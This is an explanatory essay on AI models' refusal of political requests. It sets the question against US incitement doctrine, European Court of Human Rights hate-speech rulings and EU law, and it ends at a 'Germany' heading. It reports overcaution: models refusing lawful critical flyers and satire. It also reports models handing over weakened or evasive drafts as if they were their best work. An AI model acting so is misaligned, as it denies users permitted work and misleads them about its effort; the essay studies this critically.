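# When should an AI model refuse political requests? What US, European and African incitement law suggests

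## What is decided when a model refuses a political request?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models, and people use them to write political material such as speeches, protest flyers, letters to officials and satirical verse. A model carries out many of these requests and declines others, in whole or in part, and the boundary between the two is called the refusal line.

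To a user, the line between the political requests a model accepts and those it refuses can look arbitrary. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic's chatbot Claude would write a pamphlet critical of Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. The user cannot tell whether a law, a company rule or an accident of training explains the difference. Even an accident of training reflects choices about which texts the developer used and how people scored the results. For that reason, *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) treats content moderation as a set of value judgements about acceptable speech rather than a neutral technical process.

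Legislatures and courts have long made a comparable judgement about human speakers. The law of incitement sets out when words that might move others to violence, crime or hatred justify punishment. Its rules are detailed, and they conflict from one country to another.

### Persuasive, inflammatory and deceptive requests

A town council candidate who asks a model for a speech on why residents should vote for her is making a persuasive request. The speech is meant to be one-sided, which is normal in contested elections. People who object to persuasive requests usually object to the scale of the messaging or to messages tailored to one person's traits.

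An inflammatory request is a request for material that turns readers against someone, such as a leaflet telling residents that the refugee families on their street are criminals and must go. Any harm would come from how readers respond, since they may come to hate the families or attack them.

A deceptive request is for material that passes for something it is not, such as a notice on the election office's letterhead falsely stating that a polling station has moved. The notice keeps people from voting by giving them a false belief. It does not need to make anyone angry, and it does not urge anyone to break a law.

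Incitement law mainly concerns inflammatory material. Forged notices more often fall under fraud or election law. The categories overlap, since a leaflet against the refugee families may rely on an invented police statistic.

Models also decline requests that are merely persuasive. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts. All the models except DeepSeek's were more likely to produce abstract arguments on a topic than social media posts about it. The think tank suggests that the models may be more sensitive to requests that look like advocacy.

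### Where a refusal comes from

Developers first shape a model's refusals during training. They teach it to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, then adjust it with smaller, curated sets of examples and with scores that reward some answers and penalise others. Most deliberate refusal behaviour enters at this later stage, but the initial choice of text also matters because the model may reproduce gaps in that text.

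Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, set out the scoring that OpenAI used for its GPT-5 model. Each answer to a safety-related request receives a safety score *s* between 0 and 1, for how well it keeps to the company's content policy, and a helpfulness score *h* between 0 and 1. The reward is the product of the two:

r = h × s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks for the leaflet against the refugee families. A full draft might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A polite refusal that offers a leaflet on local housing policy might score 0.5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.5. Over many rounds, the model shifts towards answers with higher rewards. The content policy largely determines which answers those are, because it fixes *s*, and the formula works the same way whether the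 policy is sensible or foolish.

A model may also refuse because it has been instructed to. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a behaviour document (a company's published account of how its model should act), ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's fixed "root" rules come first, followed by its system-level rules, the instructions of outside developers who build products on the model, and then the user's instructions. Defaults that context alone can override come last. A newspaper that builds a writing tool on the model could therefore tell it to decline all campaign material, and a reader using the tool could not override that instruction.

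Automatic filters are separate programs that check requests to the model or its answers, and can block either. These filters, the instructions and any check on the user's location form the serving layer around the model. A company can set this layer differently in each country without changing the model.

A usage policy, which lists what customers may and may not do with the model, works more slowly because the company enforces it by monitoring use and suspending accounts. A customer could get every draft he asks for and lose his account a week later. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates usage policy from the behaviour document, which covers the model and leaves monitoring and enforcement to other parts of the product.

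It is hard to tell from a single refusal which of these produced it. The best evidence comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models in March 2026 with the cloud providers' safety filters switched off and a single neutral instruction to do exactly what the user asked. The models still refused 14 per cent of requests for critical flyers and satirical poems about authorities in countries that tolerate such criticism, and 34 per cent in countries where the law punishes it. This suggests that the refusals came from training, though the Board could not determine which part of it. A refusal that comes from training matters more than one from a filter because it can carry over into every product built on the model, and a business customer may find it difficult to override.

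### Answers between yes and no

OpenAI used to train its models to judge from the request whether the user meant harm, and then to comply or refuse outright. Yuan and colleagues show that this approach was brittle. An older model fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks, but refused to give the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious. Their replacement method evaluates the answer instead and gives the model three options: answer directly, give a limited answer that stays within the policy, or decline with a short reason and an alternative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives.

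A model can partly answer a political request in many ways. It may write a leaflet about pressure on local housing but leave out the accusation against refugees, or draft a speech and note that one of the figures looks doubtful. The Oversight Board also found evasions, which it counted as refusals. These included limericks that were supposed to mock a leader but contained no criticism, and balanced surveys in reply to a question that demanded yes or no. Counting them is fair in a study of whether users get what they ask for, but a definition that excluded evasions would have produced lower refusal figures.

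A weakened draft can be worse than an open refusal if the user takes it for the model's best work. Anthropic's guidance, as quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, is that Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, though it need not give its reasons. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) treats the reasons models give as wording that models are trained to produce when refusing, which makes them poor evidence of what caused the refusal.

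### Drafting and publishing

Much of the debate about AI and political speech uses terms from social media, where a platform decides whether to remove a post. By then the post has an author, a date and an audience, and the platform can count how many people have shared it and read the comments.

A model complies with or refuses a request before anyone has published the text. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, point out that a chatbot's output does not go to the public automatically. It goes only to the user, who may deliver a speech to a thousand people, hand it in as homework or delete it. OpenAI concedes that its model rarely has information about the user's full situation, their intent or how they will later use the text.

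Developers have some reason to be lenient, because a draft that only the user reads doesn't stir up anyone else. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama went through the six factors of the UN's Rabat Plan of Action, a guide to telling incitement to hatred from protected speech, and concluded that one of them, the extent of dissemination, is probably less worrying for chatbots than for social media. But developers also have a reason to be cautious, because they lose control of the text once the user copies it, whereas a platform can see how people react before acting.

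Refusing a request also affects the user differently from removing a post. Removal stops somebody's speech, but a person whose request a model declines can still write the leaflet himself and hand it out. Discussing government rules for chatbots in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, Brown (2026) explains that the user loses an answer, so the interest at stake is the right to seek and receive information. In Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025), Calvet-Bademunt argues that heavily restricting even private answers narrows the range of perspectives a person can obtain, and that more and more people get their information from AI models.

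Refusals are also harder for anyone else to check than removed posts. Readers may notice that a post has vanished, and Meta now tells users why it removed their content, including when a government asked for the removal. Only the user sees a refusal in a private chat, so people can find patterns only by running the same request many times and comparing the results.

Brown discusses the philosopher Sarah Fisher's view that a user controls too little of a model's output to be its sole author, but that the speech becomes attributable to him once he adopts it, for instance by pasting it into a post. Brown doubts that anyone has said precisely what adopting a text involves. If Fisher is broadly right, what incitement law usually regulates, a person addressing other people, happens only after the model has produced the text.

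### A company's choice and a state's censorship

Free speech law restrains governments. It does not normally require a private company to help someone write a pamphlet, even if the constitution forbids the state to punish them for publishing it. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama think AI companies refuse far too much, but they accept that developers have free speech rights of their own and no legal duty to follow human rights standards in their content policies.

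In the United States those rights may be strong. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court reasoned that the First Amendment protects the expressive choices social media platforms make when they apply their content standards. Brown thinks the same reasoning arguably covers an AI company that prevents its chatbot from producing certain kinds of speech. He adds that this is a very American argument, and that one can doubt whether a guardrail expresses anything. Either way, a developer whose model refuses to write a lawful campaign speech may be making a bad decision without censoring anyone in the legal sense.

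The distinction is less clear when a government pressures the company. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Other governments make requests less publicly. If a company has its model refuse to criticise a foreign leader because that leader's officials asked, the refusal still looks to the user like the company's own choice.

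The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which no court enforces against developers, fill part of the gap. Under these principles, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, and to look for ways to honour those rights when local law conflicts with them.

### Why a developer might borrow from incitement law

The law offers developers decided cases to draw on. OpenAI likens its behaviour document to a constitution, which states principles but still needs rulings on cases its drafters did not foresee. Courts have issued such rulings on inflammatory speech for generations, with both sides represented and reasons given in writing. Developers don't have to copy the legal tests themselves, and a test for sending people to prison may be a poor guide to what a writing tool should produce.

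A company that follows a public standard can also defend where it draws the line to people who dislike the result. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama argue that vague policies leave a company exposed to informal government pressure because it has no clear rule to point to. The choice of standard is still contested. The Future of Free Speech regards the First Amendment as the strongest protection available but rejects it as a practical benchmark for a worldwide comparison because it protects speech that many other democracies prohibit.

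The decision also involves the company's own legal position. The US statute Section 230 shields online services from liability for what their users post, but some scholars think it does not cover text that a model generates itself. One goal of OpenAI's *Model Spec* is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith likewise allow Anthropic's more specific guidelines to take legal constraints and reputation into account. They also warn that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe". A developer that thinks only about liability will drift into over-refusal, declining requests that the rule, correctly read, allows.

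### The legal vocabulary

Five terms recur in nearly every incitement case. A speaker at a tenants' meeting can illustrate them.

If she argues that the eviction laws are unjust and that tenants would be right to break them, she is engaging in **advocacy**, which means arguing for a view or a course of action, even an unlawful one, without urging a specific act now. Telling the room to go and smash the landlord's windows would be **incitement**, which means urging others to commit violence or another crime. Some laws also count stirring up hatred or discrimination as incitement, even when the speaker calls for no crime. This broader definition covers much of what people call hate speech, meaning speech that attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion.

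**Imminence** means that the unlawful act is expected almost at once, so "tonight" may satisfy it and "when the day comes" does not. **Intent** means that the speaker's purpose is for the harm to occur. A speaker may instead merely know that some listeners might riot, or ignore the risk, and legal systems disagree about whether that is enough. **Likelihood** is the chance that the harm would follow, given who is listening and where. The sentence about the windows is more dangerous before an angry crowd outside the landlord's office than in a half-empty lecture hall. The Brandenburg test, the US rule, requires all three before the state may punish advocacy, while many European and African laws require less.

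## What does US law allow the state to punish?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech. But for much of the twentieth century, American courts let the government imprison people for political speeches and pamphlets that they would protect today. The 1969 Brandenburg test ended most of those prosecutions.

### From "clear and present danger" to Brandenburg

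In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man whose pamphlets urged resistance to the draft in the First World War. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the government could punish words that created "a clear and present danger" of an evil Congress had a right to prevent. In the same term, despite this seemingly strict test, the Court upheld the socialist leader Eugene Debs's conviction for an anti-war speech. Holmes soon dissented over how his colleagues applied the test.

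*Dennis v. United States* (1951) loosened the rule further. The defendants were Communist Party leaders who had agreed to teach Marxist doctrine. The Court upheld their convictions with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which judges weighed the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", against the invasion of free speech. Written as an inequality, the state could punish speech when

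p × G > C

where p is the probability of the harm, G is its gravity and C is the cost of restricting the speech. The violent overthrow of the government is so grave that even a tiny p can satisfy the inequality. The formula also has no term for time, so it can cover a revolution that nobody expects soon.

The case that replaced this approach began with a rally on an Ohio farm. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a Cincinnati television reporter to film it. The footage showed hooded figures, some armed, burning a cross. Brandenburg warned that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court continued to suppress the white race, "it's possible that there might have to be some revengeance taken". An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to between one and ten years in prison under a 1919 statute against advocating violence as a means of political reform. About twenty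 states had passed similar laws, and the Supreme Court had upheld California's in *Whitney v. California* (1927).

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction and overruled *Whitney*. It held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only when it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and also "likely to incite or produce such action". In a short, unsigned opinion, the Court presented this as a principle established by earlier decisions and treated *Dennis* as consistent with it. That reading of *Dennis* is hard to believe, because its test did not require imminence. Justice William Douglas wrote in his concurrence that *Dennis* had distorted "clear and present danger" beyond recognition, and he wanted to abandon the phrase altogether.

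### Directed to lawless action

The words "directed to" cover both what the speech urges and what the speaker wants. On the first point, the Brandenburg opinion quotes an earlier case that distinguished teaching the "moral necessity" of violence from "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it to such action".

The Supreme Court has described the state of mind required for incitement as specific intent, "presumably equivalent to purpose or knowledge". Knowledge means being practically certain that the harm will follow. Recklessness, which here means seeing the risk of a riot and speaking anyway, is not enough.

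A lawsuit over a campaign rally in Louisville in March 2016 tested how much the words themselves matter. Donald Trump, then a candidate, responded to protesters five times with "get 'em out of here". Members of the audience shoved three of them and punched one in the stomach. The three sued Trump for inciting a riot, and a district judge let the claim proceed.

The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed. In *Nwanguma v. Trump*, Judge McKeague (2018) applied a three-part version of the Brandenburg test: the speech must explicitly or implicitly encourage violence or lawbreaking, the speaker must intend that result, and imminent violence must be likely. Under this test, a speaker whose words do not encourage violence is protected even if he wants it and is likely to get it. Trump had also said "don't hurt 'em", which the panel thought ruled out a call to riot.

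The ACLU (2017), a civil liberties organisation, took a similar view before the appeal, saying the case was closer than most but still fell short of incitement. Judge Helene White agreed with the result under Kentucky's riot statute, but she thought her colleagues gave too much weight to "don't hurt 'em" and did not need to decide the constitutional question. She had a point about the disclaimer, because a speaker can add one without meaning it. The requirement about words is easier to defend, because without it a prosecutor could base a whole case against an unpopular politician's ordinary speech on what he was probably hoping for.

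### Imminent

In May 1970 more than a hundred anti-war demonstrators blocked a street at Indiana University. As the sheriff and his deputies cleared it, Gregory Hess said loudly, "We'll take the fucking street later", or possibly "again". The sheriff arrested him for disorderly conduct. Two witnesses testified that Hess did not seem to be urging the crowd back into the street or speaking to anyone in particular.

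In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) the Supreme Court threw out the conviction. The majority reasoned that Hess was at best urging moderation for the present and at worst advocating illegal action "at some indefinite future time", which a state may not punish. Justice William Rehnquist dissented, arguing that the sentence could equally have meant more or less immediate action against the police, and that the trial court was entitled to read it that way. His objection is fair, since "later" might have meant in ten minutes. The Court has never set a number of hours or days beyond which an act stops being imminent.

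*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* (1982) involved much more violent language. In 1966, Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants. Their demands included desegregated schools and jobs in the shops. In April 1969, three days after a police officer shot and killed a young Black man, the civil rights organiser Charles Evers told several hundred people that if they used the "racist stores", "we're gonna break your damn neck". The merchants sued, and the Mississippi courts held Evers, the NAACP and many others liable for losses from the boycott.

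The Supreme Court reversed. Some supporters of the boycott had fired at houses and thrown a brick through a windscreen. But with one possible exception, the violence that the trial judge could date to 1966 came weeks or months after Evers's speech that April, and the judge found no violence after his 1969 speech. The justices accepted that Evers's words might have sounded like an invitation to unlawful "discipline", but they treated the speeches as passionate appeals for unity, which an advocate must be free to make without choosing every phrase carefully.

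The Court added that if violence had followed the speech, there would have been "a substantial question" about Evers's liability, and that a speaker might have to pay for unlawful acts that follow "within a reasonable period". A reasonable period sounds longer than "imminent", and the Court did not explain how to reconcile the two.

### Likely

Courts have said least about likelihood, because most prosecutions fail before a court needs to consider it. Brandenburg would have been a good case for considering it, since only the participants and journalists attended the filmed cross-burning and there was no crowd to incite.

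An angry reaction does not by itself make a speech incitement. The judges in *Nwanguma* relied on *Bible Believers v. Wayne County* (2015), in which Christian evangelists had insulted Islam before a largely Muslim crowd at a festival in Dearborn, Michigan. The crowd's violent reaction was predictable, but the evangelists' speech remained protected because they had not encouraged violence. If a hostile audience were enough to remove that protection, people could silence any speaker they disliked by threatening to riot.

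### The speech of 6 January 2021

On the day Congress met to certify Joe Biden's election, President Trump told supporters near the White House to "fight like hell" and to walk to the Capitol. A crowd then broke into the building. Members of Congress and police officers sued him. In *Thompson v. Trump* (2022), the US District Court for the District of Columbia refused to dismiss the claims, rejecting his argument that the First Amendment protected his speech.

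Judge Amit Mehta conceded that Trump had not explicitly encouraged violence. He nevertheless found it plausible that the words were an implicit call for it, given the circumstances:

- Trump had told supporters for weeks that fraud had cost him the election.
- He would have known that some of them had been violent at earlier protests and that militia groups were calling for violence that day.
- He had named the people he blamed, and he sent the crowd to the place where they were working, on a march for which the rally had no permit.

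"Plausible" is a low standard. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that Trump incited the riot.

After the Supreme Court decided *Counterman v. Colorado*, a 2023 case on threats, Trump asked Judge Mehta to reconsider. His lawyers argued that a court must first look at the words alone, and that a speaker's intent can excuse dangerous words but cannot turn innocent ones into incitement. In *Lee v. Trump* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this approach because incitement, in the words of *Counterman*, lies in "particular words used in particular contexts". The lawyers had given the example of a rapper who shouts "Fight like hell!" at a concert and whose fans then attack the security guards. Judge Mehta answered that the rapper would be protected unless he had also spent weeks telling fans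 that someone had robbed them, knew they had come armed to take back what was stolen, and then sent thousands of them to where the culprits were.

The law professor Jonathan Turley (2022) identified a weakness in the rulings early, in *A Game of What-Aboutism*. Other speakers at the same rally used language at least as violent. According to the Free Speech Center's *Thompson v. Trump*, Rudy Giuliani called for "trial by combat" and Representative Mo Brooks spoke of "kicking ass". Turley objects that Judge Mehta never made clear why those words were protected and Trump's "fight like hell" was not. The best answer is that Trump told the crowd where to go, but that relies more on circumstances than on words, and a speaker may struggle to predict what a judge will assume he knew about his audience.

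Judge Mehta accepted that there was substantial ground for disagreement and sent the question for immediate appeal. The Justice Department has since told the appeals court that the speech was an official act (Law360, *DOJ Says Trump's Jan. 6 Speech Was An Official Act*). If the judges agree, they could end the claims over the speech without deciding whether it was incitement.

Colorado's highest court went further than Judge Mehta. In *Anderson v. Griswold* (2023), after a trial on the facts, it held that Trump's speech met the Brandenburg test for incitement and that the Constitution's ban on insurrectionists holding office kept him off the state's primary ballot. The majority drew on expert evidence about how violent supporters had come to understand Trump's language over several years. The US Supreme Court reversed in 2024 because states cannot enforce that ban against candidates for federal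 office. It did not rule on incitement, so the Colorado court's reasoning on that question has never been fully reviewed on appeal.

### Speech the state can punish without imminence

The Brandenburg test covers advocacy. Several other kinds of speech fall outside it, and the state can punish them even if any harm is months away.

**Threats** harm people by frightening them, whether or not anyone acts. In *Counterman*, a man had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he did not know. The Supreme Court held that the state must prove at least recklessness, meaning he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his messages as threatening violence. The justices set a lower standard than for incitement because threats are further from political debate, so a mistaken prosecution does less harm to dissent. But a violent remark about a politician is not always a threat.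 In 1969 the Court reversed the conviction of a young man who told a discussion group that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Lyndon Johnson. The justices took this as a crude way of opposing the president.

**Solicitation and facilitation** mean intentionally urging or helping someone to commit a particular unlawful act. Asking a friend to burn down a named party office next month is solicitation, even though the crime is not imminent. *United States v. Hansen* (2023) concerned a federal law against "encouraging or inducing" non-citizens to enter or stay in the country illegally. Read literally, the law might have covered a person who told a relative not to leave. The Supreme Court upheld the law by reading those words narrowly, to mean solicitation and facilitation as criminal law usually defines them.

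**Material support** for terrorist organisations can consist entirely of peaceful speech. The plaintiffs in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) wanted to teach the PKK, a Kurdish armed group on the US terrorism list, how to petition the United Nations and settle disputes through international law. The Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid this because the help might give the group legitimacy and free its resources for violence. Anyone acting independently may write an article praising the PKK, but writing it in coordination with the group or under its direction can be a crime. Who the text is written for may therefore matter more than what it urges.

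**Instructions for crime** can fall outside First Amendment protection. In 1993, a man murdered three people in Maryland, closely following *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers published by Paladin Enterprises. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit let the victims' relatives sue the publisher. The judges reasoned that the Brandenburg test protects abstract advocacy, and that detailed instructions supplied to help murderers are closer to aiding the crime.

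The ruling has limited reach. To get an early decision on the constitutional question, Paladin agreed that the court could assume the company intended criminals to use the book. Few publishers would concede that, and the parties settled before trial. A chemistry textbook or a crime novel would raise much harder questions. Still, the case suggests that in the United States, a leaflet explaining how to make a petrol bomb carries more legal risk than one calling for revolution.

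### Does imminence suit online speech?

The main argument for the rule is distrust of the officials who would apply a looser one. Douglas reviewed the older prosecutions in his *Brandenburg* concurrence and concluded that the threats were "often loud but always puny", and that nervous judges had made them seem serious. *Claiborne* supports his argument, because Mississippi's courts were ready to make civil rights campaigners pay for a largely peaceful boycott. The Supreme Court stopped them by applying the rule it had written in a Klansman's case.

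The imminence requirement also rests on Justice Louis Brandeis's argument in *Whitney* that if there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, the remedy is more speech, and only an emergency justifies suppression. On this view, Hess's "later" matters because it leaves time for somebody to talk the crowd out of acting.

Critics reply that this account assumes a speaker facing a crowd. A post can stay online for years, and its author may know nothing about the person who reads it and acts. People may also become violent after reading hundreds of posts by different authors, none of whom called for immediate action. Counter-speech also cannot work in a closed group whose members never see it.

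The likelihood requirement becomes awkward as well. Suppose that a million people read a post and each has a one-in-a-million chance of committing an attack because of it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

An attack is then more likely than not, although any particular reader will almost certainly do nothing. The Brandenburg opinion does not settle which of these probabilities counts. Mei (2026) argues more broadly in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that free speech doctrine now blocks so many attempts to deal with online harms, including those from AI-generated content, that it works as "a generalized veto on governance".

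However, a news report, a song or a religious text with enough readers would also pass the 50 per cent mark, so a rule based on this arithmetic would mostly penalise popularity. It would also bring back the reasoning of *Dennis*, which allowed the state to punish speech that was unlikely to cause harm if the possible harm was grave enough. Requiring intent would exclude the news report, but officials would again be guessing at the motives of people they dislike.

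Existing law also covers more online speech than the criticism suggests. The rules on threats and solicitation apply to private messages as they do to letters. A post can also be incitement to imminent lawless action if it tells people already gathered outside a courthouse to break down the doors. Courts can take a long build-up into account too. In *Lee v. Trump*, Judge Mehta treated weeks of earlier claims as context for the final call to march, and he ruled that the plaintiffs may rely on nearly all the tweets at issue from Trump's personal account. One exception was a tweet sent at 2:24 p.m. on the day of the riot, which he ruled was an official act.

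That approach still requires a final call to act. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect the First Amendment to protect text that people create with language models, so the same limit would probably apply to a law against inflammatory drafts. If a group spends a year posting that the refugees in a town are vermin, and a reader who has never spoken to its members attacks a hostel, the posts are generally lawful in the US unless they threatened someone or urged a crime.

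## What more do European laws forbid?

In most European countries, prosecutors could charge the people who posted that refugees were vermin, even if nobody had called for an attack. The usual offence is inciting hatred. Prosecutors don't have to show that the words were about to cause an unlawful act, because hatred is a feeling, not a crime. Some countries also punish people who deny a genocide or glorify terrorism.

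National parliaments write these offences, within limits set by two European organisations. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, which include Turkey and the United Kingdom, and decides how far a state may go in punishing speech. The European Union, a separate organisation, sets the minimum that its 27 members must punish.

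### How the Strasbourg court reviews a conviction

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression, including ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". Its second paragraph allows restrictions, and the judges test each one with three questions:

1. **Was it prescribed by law?** The offence must be clear enough for people to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, that their words could lead to punishment.
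2. **Did it pursue a legitimate aim?** Article 10 lists the permitted aims, which include preventing disorder or crime and protecting the rights of others.
3. **Was it necessary in a democratic society?** The state must show a "pressing social need", give relevant and sufficient reasons, and keep the penalty proportionate.

The third question decides most cases. National authorities have some discretion in answering it, which the Court calls their margin of appreciation. The margin is narrow for political speech and wider for speech that incites violence. Intent, imminence and likelihood can all affect the result, but the Court does not require any of them, whereas the Brandenburg test requires all three. The Court may accept a light fine but reject a prison sentence for the same words.

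Article 17 can remove this protection altogether. It prevents people from using Convention rights to destroy the rights of others. When the judges apply it, they normally reject the complaint without weighing the penalty against the speech. The Council of Europe says it covers speech that incites hatred, glorifies violence or casts doubt on "clearly established historical facts". But the judges often don't apply Article 17 and instead go through the Article 10 questions, even for speech they strongly condemn.

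A ruling against the speaker means only that his state was entitled to punish him. Another state can leave the same leaflet lawful.

### Two election campaigns

On 25 February 1994 Necmettin Erbakan, who later became prime minister, spoke at a local election rally in Bingöl, in south-east Turkey. Islamist extremists had recently killed people in the region. According to the prosecution, he told the crowd that Turkey now had two parties, the just and the unjust, instead of twelve, and that every party except his own loved "the infidel".

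Prosecutors charged Erbakan with inciting hatred more than four years after the rally. In 2000 a state security court convicted him using a video recording that he said was unreliable, and sentenced him to a year in prison and a fine. An official who attended the rally had reported at the time that it complied with the law and that Erbakan had talked about a cement factory.

In *Affaire Erbakan c. Turquie* (*Erbakan v. Turkey*, 2006), the Strasbourg judges found by six votes to one that Turkey had violated Article 10. They thought the speech was hard to reconcile with pluralism and stressed that politicians must avoid words that feed intolerance. But they found the evidence poor and the sentence severe enough to deter other politicians, even though Erbakan never served it. Turkey also had not shown that the speech created a "present risk" or an "imminent" danger when the prosecution began.

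This only slightly resembles the Brandenburg test. The judges took the language of imminence from Turkey's defence of the conviction, and they looked for danger at the time of the prosecution, whereas an American court would ask whether violence was imminent when Erbakan spoke.

Three years later the Court accepted a conviction for speech that did not call for violence. Daniel Féret, a Belgian member of parliament, led the far-right Front National and was responsible for its leaflets. In them the party proposed sending immigrants home, giving Belgians and Europeans priority for jobs and creating separate social security funds for immigrants. In one leaflet it complained that a refugee centre was poisoning the lives of its neighbours. A poster about the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed a veiled woman and a man in a turban under the words "the couscous clan".

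The Brussels Court of Appeal convicted Féret of inciting discrimination, segregation and hatred, though it found no incitement to violence as such. It ordered him to do 250 hours of work helping immigrants integrate, with ten months in prison if he failed to do it, and barred him from standing for election for ten years.

*Affaire Féret c. Belgique* (2009), or *Féret v. Belgium*, found no violation of Article 10, by four votes to three. The majority held that insulting, ridiculing or defaming part of the population can be incitement to hatred, even without a call for violence or any other crime. They accepted that parties may propose solutions to immigration problems, but not by advocating racial discrimination or humiliating people. They also saw a need for more caution during election campaigns, when slogans displace argument and racist messages do more damage.

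Judge András Sajó dissented, joined by two colleagues. He pointed out that most of the statements attacked the government or made vague policy proposals to it, and did not ask the public to do anything. The majority had also read the leaflets together, so a cartoon from September 2001 affected how it interpreted texts the party had distributed in 1999. According to Voorhoof's note on the judgment, *European Court of Human Rights* (2009), the dissenters would have allowed criminal convictions only for direct incitement to violence or discriminatory acts.

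The dissent has the better argument on the policy proposals. Voters need to know what a party would do in office, and a rule against advocating discriminatory laws can keep that from them. The majority is more convincing on the cartoon, which proposed no policy and linked Muslims in general with mass murder. If a developer followed *Féret* in deciding what its model should refuse, the model would have to decline requests for some campaign leaflets that urge no action except voting.

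### Denying a genocide

Doğu Perinçek, the chairman of the Turkish Workers' Party, told three audiences in Switzerland in 2005 that the massacres and deportations of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire from 1915 onwards were not genocide. He called the allegation "an international lie" but did not deny that massacres had taken place. A Lausanne court convicted him of denying a genocide and imposed a suspended penalty of 9,000 Swiss francs, a fine of 3,000 francs and 1,000 francs in compensation to an Armenian association.

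The Strasbourg judges examined the case twice. The second time they sat as a Grand Chamber, the panel of seventeen that hears the most important cases, and found a violation by ten votes to seven, as Voorhoof records. The European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), a press release, lists the considerations that led to this result:

- Perinçek was speaking on a matter of public interest and did not call for hatred or intolerance. He blamed "imperialists" more than Armenians.
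- Switzerland had no heightened tension over the issue and no direct link with the events of 1915.
- The statements did not injure the dignity of Armenians so badly that they required a criminal penalty.
- No international law obliged Switzerland to punish them.
- The Swiss courts appeared to have punished him simply for disagreeing with the established view.
- A criminal conviction is one of the most serious ways to interfere with speech.

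The judgment also summarized the factors from earlier hate speech cases. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the political or social background was tense, whether the words, fairly read, called for or justified violence, hatred or intolerance, and how the speaker delivered them and what harm they could cause. The outcome can depend on the medium. Judges had treated a poem as less dangerous than a message in the mass media, and had considered a live television debate less dangerous because opponents could answer. When campaigners left leaflets in school pupils' lockers, the judges counted that against them.

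The judges treat Holocaust denial differently. They presume that it incites hatred of Jews even when it is presented as impartial research, and they consider it especially dangerous in countries that lived through Nazi rule. Armenia told the Court that this distinction was invidious because it treated the Holocaust as the only modern genocide that could be clearly proved. The International Federation for Human Rights proposed letting states punish denial of any genocide if the speaker intended to incite hatred or discrimination. This rule would treat the victims of different genocides alike, but it would also require proof of motive in each case, which the current presumption makes unnecessary for Holocaust denial.

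Ten judges thought the Convention protected Perinçek from punishment. The seven dissenters disagreed with them about what he meant, whether he had a racist motive and how his case differed from Holocaust denial. Garibian, a legal scholar, notes in Agos' interview *Sévane Garibian* that some of the dissenters would have applied Article 17, on the grounds that he had abused the Convention.

### What EU law requires

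The European Union adopted Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA to make its members' criminal laws on racism more alike. Member states must punish anyone who intentionally and publicly incites violence or hatred against a group, or a member of a group, defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. They must also punish people who publicly condone, deny or grossly trivialise genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes against such a group, but only if they do so in a manner likely to incite violence or hatred. The decision did not bind Switzerland, which is not an EU member, and Swiss law did not require that likelihood when the courts convicted Perinçek.

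The text gives governments several ways to narrow these offences:

- A state may punish only conduct that is likely to disturb public order or that is threatening, abusive or insulting.
- It may limit the offences of denial and gross trivialisation to crimes that a court has established in a final decision, and may require that court to be an international one.
- It may treat attacks on religion as covered only when they are a pretext for attacking people over their race, descent or origin.

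The decision keeps the Brandenburg test's requirement of intent but drops imminence. It also replaces the likelihood of a crime with the likelihood of hatred, and for direct incitement to hatred it requires no likelihood at all unless the state chooses the narrower public order version. Because each state has such choices, a leaflet can be criminal in one EU country and lawful in its neighbour even though both have implemented the decision correctly.

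### Germany

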